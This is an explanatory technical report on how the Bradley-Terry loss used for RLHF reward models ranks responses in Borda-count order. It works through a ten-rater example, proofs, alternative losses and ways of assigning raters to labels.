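# Does the Bradley-Terry loss in RLHF reward models compute a Borda count?

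## What does a reward model's training loss do, and what is a Borda count?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training language models on people's judgments of their answers. Developers use it because nobody can write down in advance everything that makes an answer good, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. The developer uses many such judgments to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single number, and then trains the language model to produce answers with high numbers. The people judging the answers often disagree. A single number per answer can't represent their disagreement, so training the reward model has to combine their views, as an election combines votes. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that under certain conditions the usual training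 procedure ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda.

In this report, a response is one answer to a prompt, and a rater is whoever judges responses, usually a person but sometimes another model. Raters correspond to voters in voting theory, and responses correspond to candidates.

### From comparisons to a trained language model

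A developer collects prompts, has a language model write two or more responses to each, and asks raters which of two responses is better. The developer then fits the reward model to the raters' answers, which are called labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Lambert, describes the usual way to build a reward model, which is to attach a small linear layer to a language model. The layer turns the language model's internal representation of a prompt and response into one number. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the original language model so that its responses receive higher rewards. A penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, keeps the trained model close to the reference policy, which is the language model before this training.

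Christiano and colleagues used this method in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). They showed people pairs of short movie clips of an agent's behaviour. A person could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or decline to compare them, in which case the researchers left the pair out. They treated the reward as a "latent factor explaining the human's judgments" and compared it to a chess rating. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other, and the difference between two clips' rewards predicts how often a person picks one over the other.

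### The Bradley-Terry formula and its loss

The link between a gap in reward and a probability of choice is the Bradley-Terry formula. Write r(a) for the reward of response a. Then

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 5 to every reward would leave all the predicted probabilities the same. A reward of 7 is therefore meaningful only relative to the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

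Ernst Zermelo worked out the formula for chess tournaments in the late 1920s. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, unaware of his work. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traces his interest to taste tests, where no instrument measures what the taster experiences and judging a few samples at a time is easier because the palate tires. In the older notation, each item has a positive "worth", and the probability that a beats b is a's worth divided by the sum of the two worths. Setting the reward to the logarithm of the worth gives the version above.

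To train a reward model, the developer needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the current rewards fit the labels. Suppose a rater has preferred a to b. The Bradley-Terry loss for that one label is

−log σ(r(a) − r(b)),

which is minus the (natural) logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the choice the rater in fact made. If the two responses have equal rewards, the loss is 0.69. If a leads by 2, it falls to 0.13, and if a trails by 2, it rises to 2.13. A lead of 4 brings it down only to 0.02, so widening a lead that is already comfortable gains very little, whereas a confident prediction in the wrong direction costs a great deal. Training changes the reward model's parameters so as to lower the average of this quantity over all labels. Statisticians would recognise the procedure as maximum likelihood: it looks for the rewards under which the observed labels are most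 probable.

With many raters, the same pair of responses can collect labels in both directions. Let p(a,b), the pairwise share, be the fraction of labels on the pair that prefer a to b, so that p(b,a) = 1 − p(a,b). Labels of the first kind each contribute −log σ(r(a) − r(b)) and the others −log σ(r(b) − r(a)). The average loss on the pair is therefore

−p(a,b) log σ(r(a) − r(b)) − p(b,a) log σ(r(b) − r(a)),

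and if raters compare every pair equally often, the loss for the whole dataset is the average of this expression over the pairs. Siththaranjan and colleagues start their analysis from the loss in this form.

For a single pair, the loss is smallest when the predicted probability, σ(r(a) − r(b)), equals p(a,b), the share of labels that favour a. If that share is 60 percent, the best lead for a, r(a) − r(b), is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With only two responses, training therefore gives the higher reward to the one the majority prefers. With a third response, c, the lead of a over c must equal the lead of a over b plus the lead of b over c, whatever the labels on those three pairs are.

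### Ten raters, three responses

The example used throughout has ten raters judging three responses, a, b and c, to one prompt. Each rater has a definite ranking and labels every pair according to it.

| Number of raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | a | b | c |
| 3 | b | c | a |
| 1 | c | b | a |

Six of the ten raters place a above b, so p(a,b) = 0.6. The same six place a above c, so p(a,c) = 0.6. Everyone except the last rater places b above c, so p(b,c) = 0.9. The loss depends on the raters' rankings only through these three shares. A different table, with five raters ranking a > b > c, one ranking a > c > b and four ranking b > c > a, would produce the same shares and hence the same loss for every choice of rewards.

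### Noisy judgments and real disagreement

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than twenty derivations of the Bradley-Terry model. The one most directly relevant to raters goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It assumes that each item has a true strength, and that a judge perceives each strength with some random error and picks the item that seems stronger. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this gives the Thurstone-Mosteller model. If they follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that describes the largest of many random quantities, it gives the Bradley-Terry formula. In practice the two models usually fit data about equally well.

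On this account, a share of 0.6 for a over b means that a is slightly better and that any one judgment has a 40 percent chance of being wrong. More labels give a better estimate of a fact that is the same for everyone. Condorcet's jury theorem is a closely related idea from voting theory. If jurors judge independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the jury grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* presents the theorem as an argument for majority rule.

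By contrast, each of the ten raters would give the same label if asked again, and neither the six who prefer a to b nor the other four are mistaken. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, observe that the standard approach treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. They argue that when raters inherently disagree, fitting a reward model is no longer just estimation but a way of aggregating preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues treat the rater's identity as "hidden context", which influences the label but is never an input to the reward model.

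Bradley and Terry recognized the difference in 1952. In an example that Bradley retells, two judges tasted roast pork from hogs raised on three diets, and each judge compared every pair of diets five times. For the first judge, diet one won only one of its ten comparisons, while each of the other two diets won seven. For the second judge, diet one did best, with seven wins against five and three. When the judges' results are added together, the diets have 8, 12 and 10 wins out of 20. A statistical test on these pooled wins showed no clear difference between the diets (a chi-square value of 1.07, where anything below about 6 is unremarkable). A separate test for disagreement between the judges gave 8.5. Both figures are approximate because there were so few tastings, but the pooled result described neither judge's preferences. Bradley and Terry could see this because they knew which judge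 had made each choice, information that developers discard when they pool raters' labels anonymously.

We can sometimes tell from the shares alone that the formula does not hold. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds of a over c equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c. In the ten-rater example, the odds of a over b are 1.5 (0.6 to 0.4) and the odds of b over c are 9, so the odds of a over c should be 13.5, a share of 0.93. The actual share is 0.6, so no assignment of rewards to the three responses can reproduce all three shares.

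A different assumption about the noise would not fix the poor fit. In *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) describe a property that Bradley-Terry shares with a broad family of models based on score differences, including the Thurstone-Mosteller model. If at least half prefer a to b and at least half prefer b to c, then the share who prefer a to c must be at least as large as the larger of those two shares. Here it would have to be at least 0.9. The fit fails mainly because these models give each response a single score, not because of the shape of the curve that converts scores into probabilities.

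A developer can still minimise the loss, because it is defined for any set of shares. Training will find the three rewards that best fit the three pairs, predicting some shares too high and others too low. The formula's original justification is no help in interpreting this compromise, but voting theorists have studied such compromises for more than two centuries.

### The Borda count, by ranks and by pairs

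In textbooks, the Borda count is defined by positions in a ranking. With three responses, each rater gives 2 points to the response ranked first, 1 to the second and 0 to the third. With m responses, the points run from m − 1 down to 0. The response with the most points wins. In the example, a gets 2 points from each of six raters and 0 from the rest, for a total of 12. Response b gets 1 point from each of the six, 2 from each of the three and 1 from the last rater, for a total of 13. Response c gets 5.

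The Borda count can also be defined without using positions. Voters choose between each pair of responses in a separate vote, and a response's score is the total number of votes it receives. Response a gets 6 votes against b and 6 against c. Response b gets 4 against a and 9 against c. Response c gets 4 against a and 1 against b.

| Response | Points from ranks | Votes against a | Votes against b | Votes against c | Total votes |
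|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 12 | – | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| b | 13 | 4 | – | 9 | 13 |
| c | 5 | 4 | 1 | – | 5 |

The totals agree, and they always will. The points that a response earns from one rater equal the number of responses that the rater places below it. Someone who ranks a first of three places two responses below it, and so votes for a in two contests; someone who ranks it second votes for it in one. Adding these votes rater by rater gives the first definition, and adding them opponent by opponent gives the second. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, puts the equality on one line, which in the present notation reads

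Borda(a) = Σ over raters i of (number of responses that i ranks below a) = Σ over responses b ≠ a of (number of raters who rank a above b).

The pairwise definition is the relevant one for reward models because raters in RLHF typically label pairs. The votes in the right-hand sum are the pairwise shares multiplied by the number of raters, so the Borda count can be calculated from the shares alone, which are the same three numbers that determine the loss. The pairwise definition also still makes sense if some raters' choices form a cycle instead of a ranking.

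Siththaranjan and colleagues use a rescaled Borda count. They average a response's pairwise shares against all the responses, counting its share against itself as one half. Response a scores (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3, or about 0.57, while b scores 0.60 and c scores 0.33. Each score is the response's point total divided by the ten raters, plus one half, all divided by the three responses. This conversion is the same for every response, so it doesn't change their order.

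### The Condorcet winner

Response b therefore wins the Borda count. But six in ten raters rank a first, and many people would think it odd to call any other response the group's choice. Borda's contemporary, the Marquis de Condorcet, held this view. A Condorcet winner is a candidate that a majority prefers to each other candidate in head-to-head comparisons. Response a is a Condorcet winner because it beats both b and c by six votes to four.

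The two rules differ because Borda's method takes into account the size of each pairwise victory, while Condorcet's considers only who wins. Here a beats both b and c narrowly, but b beats c by nine votes to one. The rankings also reflect this difference, since four raters put a last and nobody puts b last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives a larger example, with 21 voters and four candidates, in which the Borda and Condorcet winners again differ, and describes the debate over which to elect as unsettled. Michael Dummett and Donald Saari have defended electing the Borda winner, and Mathias Risse and Steven Brams the Condorcet winner.

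Condorcet's criterion does not always produce a winner. If a third of the raters rank x over y over z, another third rank y over z over x, and the rest rank z over x over y, then two thirds prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x. The majorities among the ten raters do form a consistent order, with a first, b second and c third, while the Borda count puts b first, a second and c third.

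If the shares had followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, the Borda and majority orders would have agreed. A response with a higher reward would win a majority against every response with a lower one. It would also have the larger share against any common opponent, and therefore the larger Borda count. Borda and Condorcet conflict only when the formula fails to describe the raters, as it does for these ten. A reward model trained on their labels will still rank the three responses. Does training on the Bradley-Terry loss put a first, as the majority would, or b, as Borda would?

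## Why does the fully trained loss rank responses in Borda order?

Training on the ten raters' labels puts b first, as the Borda count does, although six of the ten prefer a. This happens because, at the minimum of the Bradley-Terry loss, the number of comparisons the reward model predicts each response will win equals the number it actually won. If every pair gets the same number of labels, ranking responses by comparisons won gives the Borda order.

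### The theorem and its assumptions

Siththaranjan and colleagues state the result as Theorem 3.1 of their paper. Let m be the number of responses to a prompt, and let B(a) be the scaled Borda count of response a, which is its average pairwise share against all m responses, with p(a,a) = 1/2. If the rewards minimise the Bradley-Terry loss, then for any two responses a and b,

r(a) > r(b) if and only if B(a) > B(b).

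They assume that there are finitely many responses and that the developer picks pairs for comparison uniformly at random. They also assume unlimited labels, so that the share of labels favouring a over b is exactly the probability that a randomly drawn rater favours it. The reward model can give each response any number at all, whatever it gives the others. A neural network has less freedom, because a change in its parameters that raises one response's reward usually moves other rewards too, and Siththaranjan and colleagues set this aside for the purposes of the theory. Finally, training has to reach the minimum of the loss, so a minimum has to exist. (If the raters are unanimous there is none, since the loss keeps falling as the rewards move further apart.)

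This result also assumes that the order in which a rater sees two responses makes no difference, so that p(a,b) and p(b,a) add up to 1. Butler and Whelan (2000) point out in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* that a taster may prefer a sample simply because it came first. A developer can deal with this by showing every pair in both orders equally often and pooling the labels.

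The theorem holds even if the Bradley-Terry formula does not describe the raters and no rater's choices form a ranking. It assumes unlimited labels only so that the labels match the raters' choice probabilities. If each pair has the same finite number of labels, the rewards still rank the responses by how many comparisons they won, but luck affects how many each response wins. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem on public leaderboards, where users vote between the outputs of two AI models and the operator ranks the models with a Bradley-Terry fit. Arena, the best known of these leaderboards, typically has tens to hundreds of votes per pair of models, and when the paper was written, its top model won only 58 percent of its comparisons with the model in twentieth place. The paper cites an experiment in which other researchers entered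 identical copies of a model and one copy finished several places above the other.

### The proof

Siththaranjan and colleagues argue by contradiction in an appendix. The inequality signs in the last step are printed backwards. The argument is sound once they are reversed, but a direct proof is shorter.

Start with a single pair, and write t for the lead r(a) − r(b). The slope of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), so the slope of the pair's average loss is

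−p(a,b)(1 − σ(t)) + p(b,a)σ(t) = σ(t) − p(a,b).

The slope of the loss with respect to a's lead over b is the predicted share who prefer a minus the actual share. If the model predicts that 70 percent prefer a to b and only 60 percent do, the slope is 0.1, so reducing the lead will reduce the loss.

The reward r(a) appears in m − 1 pairs, one for each opponent c. At the minimum, the slopes from these pairs must add up to zero, since otherwise a small change in r(a) would lower the loss. Hence

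Σ over c ≠ a of σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ over c ≠ a of p(a,c).

If a is compared once with each other response, and a randomly drawn rater chooses the winner each time, the left side is the number of wins the reward model predicts for a, and the right side is a's average number of wins. The predictions for individual comparisons may all be wrong, but the errors for each response sum to zero.

These sums leave out a itself, so they run over a slightly different list of opponents for each response. To make the lists the same, add a contest of a against itself, which contributes σ(0) = 1/2 on the left and p(a,a) = 1/2 on the right:

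Σ over all c of σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ over all c of p(a,c) = m B(a).

Let G(t) = Σ over all c of σ(t − r(c)). This is the number of wins the model would predict for a new response with reward t if it were compared once with each existing response. G is the same function for every response a, and the equation above becomes G(r(a)) = m B(a). Each term of G increases with t, so G does too. A response with a higher reward therefore has a higher Borda count, and responses with equal rewards have equal Borda counts, which proves the theorem.

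The proof uses only the fact that the slopes cancel. Whenever they cancel, the rewards minimise the loss, because the loss is convex (bowl-shaped). It is convex because each pair's slope, σ(t) − p(a,b), increases with the lead t.

### Adding a constant or a penalty

Because the loss depends only on leads, minimizing it determines the rewards only up to an added constant. The loss is strictly convex in the leads, but Siththaranjan and colleagues describe it as strictly convex in the rewards, which would allow only one minimum. Choosing a single solution requires a convention. Hays and colleagues mention requiring the rewards to sum to zero, and Fang and colleagues list setting one chosen reward to zero as an alternative.

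A penalty on large rewards also settles the matter, and it guarantees that a minimum exists. Siththaranjan and colleagues add λ/2 times the sum of the squared rewards to the loss, where λ is a positive number that the developer chooses. The balance for response a becomes

Σ over all c of σ(r(a) − r(c)) + κ r(a) = m B(a),

where κ is λ times the number of pairs. The left side is again one increasing function, the same for every response, evaluated at r(a). The rewards therefore stay in Borda order however large the penalty is. Predicted wins no longer equal actual wins, though, because the penalty pulls every reward towards zero. The model now predicts too few wins for responses with positive rewards and too many for those with negative ones.

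This penalty applies to the rewards themselves. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained their own reward models with weight decay, which shrinks the network's parameters instead, and the proof does not extend to weight decay.

### The ten raters' rewards

For the ten raters, with r(c) set to 0 and each response's shares against the other two added up, the balances for a and b are

σ(r(a) − r(b)) + σ(r(a)) = 1.2 and σ(r(b) − r(a)) + σ(r(b)) = 1.3.

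The solution is r(a) ≈ 1.03 and r(b) ≈ 1.17. Response b comes first, a second and c third, which is the Borda order. The reward model's predictions for the three pairs look like this:

| Pair | Raters who prefer the first | Model's prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 60% | 46% | −14 points |
| a over c | 60% | 74% | +14 points |
| b over c | 90% | 76% | −14 points |

The model predicts the wrong majority winner between a and b. Its error is the same size on all three pairs, because each response has only two opponents and its errors against them must cancel. The model underestimates a's chance of beating b and overestimates its chance of beating c, which leaves a's predicted total at the correct 1.2 wins.

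Siththaranjan and colleagues use the same three shares as a counterexample. They infer the order of the rewards from the theorem without fitting the rewards.

The average loss at the minimum is 0.605, compared with 0.693 if all three rewards are equal. Rewards that rank response a at least as high as b give a loss of at least 0.606. The lowest losses for the Borda order and the majority order therefore differ by about 0.001, so it is demanding to require that training reach the minimum here.

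With a penalty of κ = 1, the rewards are 0.12 for a, 0.17 for b and −0.29 for c. Without the penalty, they are 0.29, 0.44 and −0.73, after shifting them to sum to zero. The penalty shrinks the gaps by more than half but doesn't change the order.

### Borda's order, but not Borda's numbers

The theorem concerns only the order of the rewards. Their sizes are not Borda counts, and in general no linear function converts one into the other. Suppose the raters' shares follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, with rewards of 6, 1 and 0 for three responses. Their Borda counts are 0.83, 0.41 and 0.26. The gap between the top two rewards is five times the gap between the bottom two, but for the Borda counts it is less than three times.

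If the raters favor the top response even more strongly, so that its reward is 11 instead of 6, its Borda count only rises from 0.830 to 0.833. It was already winning more than 99 percent of its comparisons, and with three responses a scaled Borda count can't go above 5/6. Rewards have no upper limit, so when raters are nearly unanimous, changing a few labels can change a reward a lot. This matters when a language model is trained on the sizes of the rewards as well as their order.

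### Why only the totals matter

For any set of ten rankings, the loss depends on three pairwise shares. It turns out to depend on even less. Because log σ(t) − log σ(−t) = t, the average loss on the pair a, b is equal to

−½ [log σ(t) + log σ(−t)] − (p(a,b) − ½) t, with t = r(a) − r(b).

The part in square brackets contains no labels. In the other part, the share multiplies the lead, and the lead is just one reward minus another. Adding up over all pairs and collecting the terms for each reward gives

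−m Σ over a of (B(a) − ½) r(a).

The loss therefore depends on the labels only through their Borda counts. Two groups of raters with the same Borda counts produce the same loss for every choice of rewards, even if their pairwise shares differ.

In a second group of ten, three rank a > b > c, one ranks a > c > b, four rank b > a > c and two rank c > b > a. The points are the same as before, 12 for a, 13 for b and 5 for c. But six prefer b to a and seven prefer b to c, so b is the Condorcet winner, whereas in the original group it was a. Training on either group's labels gives rewards of 1.03 for a, 1.17 for b and 0 for c, so nobody could tell from the trained reward model which group had supplied the labels.

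The shares of the two groups differ by a shift around a triangle. Going from the first group to the second, 20 percent of raters switch from a to b when comparing those two, 20 percent switch from b to c, and 20 percent switch from c to a, so each response gains against one opponent what it loses against the other. In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) used tools from vector calculus to build a general theory of such shifts. They split a set of pairwise margins into a part that comes from giving each item a single score and a cyclic part, and they call the sum of the margins around a triangle its curl. When every pair has equal weight, the cyclic part cancels out of every item's total, so it has no effect on the Bradley-Terry loss.

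Hamilton and colleagues include an argument from Bühlmann and Huber (1963) that runs in the opposite direction, from the use of win totals to the Bradley-Terry formula. It applies to any model that gives each pair of players a probability of winning, provided the players' win totals contain all the information in the results about their strengths. If three players beat each other in a circle, reversing one game on each side of the triangle leaves every total the same, so the likelihood can't change either. That is possible only if the log odds around the triangle add up to zero, and this condition leads to the Bradley-Terry formula.

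The restriction to pairwise data also explains why the result is the Borda count rather than another system that awards points for positions. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, apart from rescalings, no other such system can be computed from pairwise shares. Their argument compares two cases with two raters each. In the first, the raters rank b > a > c and c > a > b. In the second, they rank a > b > c and c > b > a. Every pairwise share is one half in both cases, so the result should be the same. But if second place were worth more than the average of first and third, a would win in the first case and b in the second. If it were worth less, a would come last in the first case and b in the second. The steps between places must therefore be equal, as they are in Borda's system.

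Majority rule, which doesn't use points, is different because the shares show which response wins each majority contest. The ten raters' shares identify a as the Condorcet winner. The labels would have supported choosing either a or b, so a developer who ends up with b does so because of the training loss.

### What other losses would do

The proof combines two facts, and they depend on different features of the loss. One is that a response with a higher reward has a higher predicted number of wins. Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, observes that this holds for any strictly increasing curve in place of σ. (Yamasaki's own method learns the curve from the data, and the learned curve can have flat stretches. Two players with different ratings may then have the same predicted results, so Yamasaki recommends ranking by predicted wins instead of by ratings.)

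The other fact is that predicted wins equal actual wins, and here the logistic function is essential. Suppose that a developer replaces σ with another increasing curve F but still minimises minus the logarithm of the probability of each label. The slope of the loss on a pair is then

w(t) (F(t) − p(a,b)), where w(t) = F′(t) / [F(t)(1 − F(t))].

For the logistic function, w(t) is 1 whatever the lead, so the errors simply add up. Only the logistic function and stretched versions of it have a constant w.

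Thurstone's model uses the normal curve, and fitting it is called probit regression. The fit multiplies each error by a weight of about 1.6 when the two responses have equal scores, 1.8 when one leads by 1, and 2.4 when it leads by 2. An error therefore counts for more when the scores are far apart than an error of the same size when they are close, and the weighted errors sum to zero instead of the plain ones.

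This doesn't change the order for the ten raters, since probit also puts b first, but it can when the Borda counts are close. In a group of fifty raters, for example, 30 might rank a > b > c, 10 rank b > a > c, 9 rank b > c > a and one rank c > b > a. The Borda count favours a by 70 points to 69, and a Bradley-Terry fit also puts a narrowly ahead. A probit fit puts b ahead because it gives extra weight to b's 49-to-1 win over c. Response a is also the Condorcet winner, so probit disagrees with both the Borda and Condorcet rules here.

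Changing the curve therefore does not produce majority rule. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) shows that random utility models, which include the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models, do not always follow the majority.

A developer could also keep the logistic curve but use the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label (1 for a win and 0 for a loss) as the loss. The weight on each error then becomes proportional to σ(t)(1 − σ(t)). This reverses the bias, so an error at a lead of 2 counts for less than half as much as an error between two responses with equal scores.

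With squared error on the leads themselves, the Borda count comes back. Score each label +1 if the rater prefers a to b and −1 otherwise, and choose rewards so that r(a) − r(b) is as close as possible to these scores in the least-squares sense. The average score on a pair is 2p(a,b) − 1. Setting the slope to zero, with rewards that sum to zero, gives

r(a) = 2B(a) − 1.

These rewards are in Borda order and, unlike Bradley-Terry rewards, are also a linear function of the Borda count. Jiang and colleagues use this method under the name HodgeRank. *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017) presents it as a way to extend the Borda count to data in which some pairs have fewer comparisons than others, or none.

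The three fits to the ten raters, with c at zero in each case, are:

| Loss | Reward of a | Reward of b | What balances at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 1.03 | 1.17 | predicted and actual wins |
| Probit | 0.63 | 0.73 | weighted errors, with lopsided pairs counting more |
| Squared error on leads | 0.47 | 0.53 | predicted and actual average margins |

### An old result about tournaments

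In sport, complete data comes from round-robin tournaments, in which everyone plays everyone else equally often. *Extreme Score Distributions in Countable-Outcome Round-Robin Tournaments of Equally Strong Players* (2026) recounts that Zermelo estimated players' strengths by maximum likelihood and applied the method to the New York chess tournament of 1924. Bradley and Terry's roast-pork experiment had the same balanced design, so a single Bradley-Terry fit to both judges must rank the diets by their pooled wins, with the second diet at the top and the first at the bottom.

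The proof relies on the fact that the likelihood equations make each team's expected wins equal its observed wins, which Butler and Whelan credit Fienberg (1979) with showing. They also describe a procedure that Ford published in 1957 for solving these equations. Each step sets a team's new worth to its number of wins divided by a sum over its games, in which each game contributes 1 divided by the sum of the two teams' current worths. If the ten raters' three responses all start with a worth of 1, the first step gives 1.2, 1.3 and 0.5, which are the win totals divided by ten. Further steps spread the worths out until their ratio is 2.79 to 3.23 to 1, and the logarithms of these numbers are the rewards found above.

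Ties fit into the same scheme. Butler and Whelan describe a simple approach that counts a tie as half a win for each side. They also describe an extension by Davidson (1970) that treats ties as a third outcome, worth half a point to each side, and balances expected and observed points. Siththaranjan and colleagues also count one half when a rater values two responses equally.

Some writers have used the balance to argue for the model. Hamilton and colleagues cite Stob's 1984 summary of Jech's argument that it would be strange to tell a team, based only on its results, that it should have expected to win more games than it did. They object that a short run of results can be misleading, but they grant that the argument is intuitively appealing. They also describe a rating that Firth built for schedules in which some teams face stronger opponents than others, and designed to match the order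 by wins when the tournament is a round robin. A league with a full round-robin schedule doesn't need a Bradley-Terry fit to decide who finishes first, because the fit would rank the teams in the same order as their wins.

The closest predecessor in machine learning is *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data* (Rajkumar and Agarwal, 2014), which studies when algorithms recover the best ranking from random comparisons as the data grow. It proves that a version of the Borda count does so under a "low-noise" condition weaker than the Bradley-Terry model, and that, "more surprisingly", maximum likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model does too. In essence, the condition requires that whenever a majority prefers one item to another, the preferred item also has the higher average share. With complete data, the second result is unsurprising, because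 predicted wins equal actual wins and both methods therefore produce the same order. The ten raters violate the condition, because a beats b by a majority but has the lower average.

Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge the similarity and say that Rajkumar and Agarwal did not consider hidden context. Their contribution in 2023 was to apply the result to reward models trained on labels from people who disagree, without assuming that a true ranking lies behind the labels. If each rater is equally likely to supply any given label, the average share in the theorem is a rescaled Borda count. They could therefore use what voting theorists already knew about the Borda count, including that voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. In a preference dataset, the win totals that Zermelo used for games add up the choices of people who want different things.

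## What does a single rater's label stand for when raters disagree?

The ten raters' shares are averages, but a developer collects labels one at a time, each from one rater comparing one pair. If chance decides which rater gets the pair, the label is the result of what voting theorists call a random ballot. Whether many such labels add up to a Borda count depends on how the developer assigns raters to pairs.

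### The random ballot

A random ballot, also called random dictatorship, is a voting rule that draws one voter at random and adopts that voter's first choice. With the ten raters, it would pick a with probability 60 percent, b with 30 percent and c with 10 percent.

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, gave the rule as an example of a strategy-proof voting scheme, meaning one in which no voter can ever gain by misreporting a preference. A ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then its first choice wins, so voters have no reason to put anything but their true favourite at the top. Gibbard nevertheless called the rule unattractive. He also proved that every strategy-proof scheme that turns voters' rankings into probabilities is a lottery over two kinds of rule: those in which only one voter's ballot has any effect, and those that can only choose between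 two fixed alternatives. If there are three or more alternatives and the scheme must never choose one that every voter ranks below the same other alternative, only lotteries over dictators remain.

### A label is a ballot on two responses

Suppose that the ballot lists only a and b. If the developer draws one of the ten raters at random, a wins with probability 0.6, because six of the ten prefer it. Score the resulting label 1 if the rater prefers a and 0 if the rater prefers b. Its expected value is

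1 × p(a,b) + 0 × p(b,a) = p(a,b),

which is the pairwise share. The label itself is always 0 or 1, and its standard deviation here is 0.49, so one label reveals very little about the share.

The Borda count involves a second random draw, for the alternative response. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) defines a response's scaled Borda count as the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. If the alternative is the response itself, a coin toss decides the preference, which is why the earlier definition includes one half.

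Siththaranjan and colleagues prove an equivalent formula, their Proposition 3.5, by taking the draws in the other order, starting with the rater. For each rater, a's percentile is the fraction of the responses that a beats in that rater's ranking, counting a tie with itself as half a win. The Borda count is the average of these percentiles over the raters. With three responses, the percentiles are 5/6 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/6 for third, which are the usual 2, 1 and 0 points on a different scale.

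The random ballot over all three responses draws raters in the same way but favours a over b by two to one, because raters name a favourite instead of comparing pairs. A rater who ranks a > b > c gives b no vote when naming a favourite, but chooses b when comparing it with c.

A developer could use the two draws as a voting rule, drawing a pair and a rater at random and adopting the response the rater picks. Response a would win 40 percent of the time, b 43 percent and c 17 percent, in proportion to their 12, 13 and 5 Borda points. This rule is strategy-proof, since a rater's answer either decides between the two responses or has no effect. But it can choose a response that every rater ranks below another. If all the raters ranked x above y and y above z, y would still win whenever the draw produced y and z. Because the rule allows such outcomes, it doesn't contradict Gibbard's result about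 dictators. RLHF instead combines many labels before a response is chosen, so raters can gain by misreporting, as they can under any Borda count.

In their survey, Halpern and colleagues also model each label as the answer of a randomly sampled rater. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues give the closest published statement of the random-ballot reading in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026). They write that anonymous RLHF produces random dictatorships when choices are deterministic and each rater's chance of supplying a label is the same for every question. They measure a model's effect on people through its choices between two options. A random dictator who settles only two-way choices produces the pairwise shares, but those shares do not determine how often the same dictator would pick each response as the best of three.

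Everything so far assumes that the developer draws raters at random from the people whose preferences are supposed to count. How much that matters depends on why the developer wants the labels. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters, who may extend the developer's own judgment, provide evidence about some fact, or have authority of their own as representatives of a population. A random draw matters most for the third role, because the raters' authority depends on how well they represent that population. Developers who test raters against answers they wrote themselves are using raters to extend their own judgment, and the test also changes the pool. If the test answer were that a is better than b, four of the ten raters would fail, and the remaining six would agree on every comparison.

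### Three ways of assigning raters

In an election, every voter normally fills in a whole ballot, but in RLHF there is no guarantee about which raters judge which responses (Dai and Fleisig, 2024, *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*). Even if raters are assigned to responses perfectly at random, the same ten raters can produce quite different reward models, depending on the draw.

If the developer draws a new rater for every label and collects many labels on each pair, the recorded shares approach the true ones, and the fully trained reward model ranks b first, as before. This takes a lot of labels because a and b are so close. With ten labels per pair, b has more wins than a only a little over half the time. With a hundred, it does so about 80 percent of the time, and with a thousand, more than 99 percent.

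Now suppose the developer draws one rater for the prompt, and this rater compares all three pairs. The labels reproduce the rater's ranking, with two wins for the top response, one for the next and none for the last. A reward model that fits these labels ranks the responses as that rater did, so the procedure amounts to a random ballot on whole rankings. Response a comes first 60 percent of the time, b 30 percent and c 10 percent. OpenAI collected labels in roughly this way for an early chatbot model. It said it showed each rater four to nine responses to rank, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise labels per ranking.

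A third option is to draw a separate rater for each pair and collect one label from each. Response a then beats both of the others with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent. Response b beats both with probability 0.4 × 0.9, also 36 percent, and response c does so 4 percent of the time. In the remaining 24 percent of cases, the three labels form a cycle, each response has one win, and the reward model gives all three the same reward.

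| How the developer assigns raters | a first | b first | c first | Three-way tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many fresh raters for each pair | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| One rater for the whole prompt | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| One rater for each pair | 36% | 36% | 4% | 24% |

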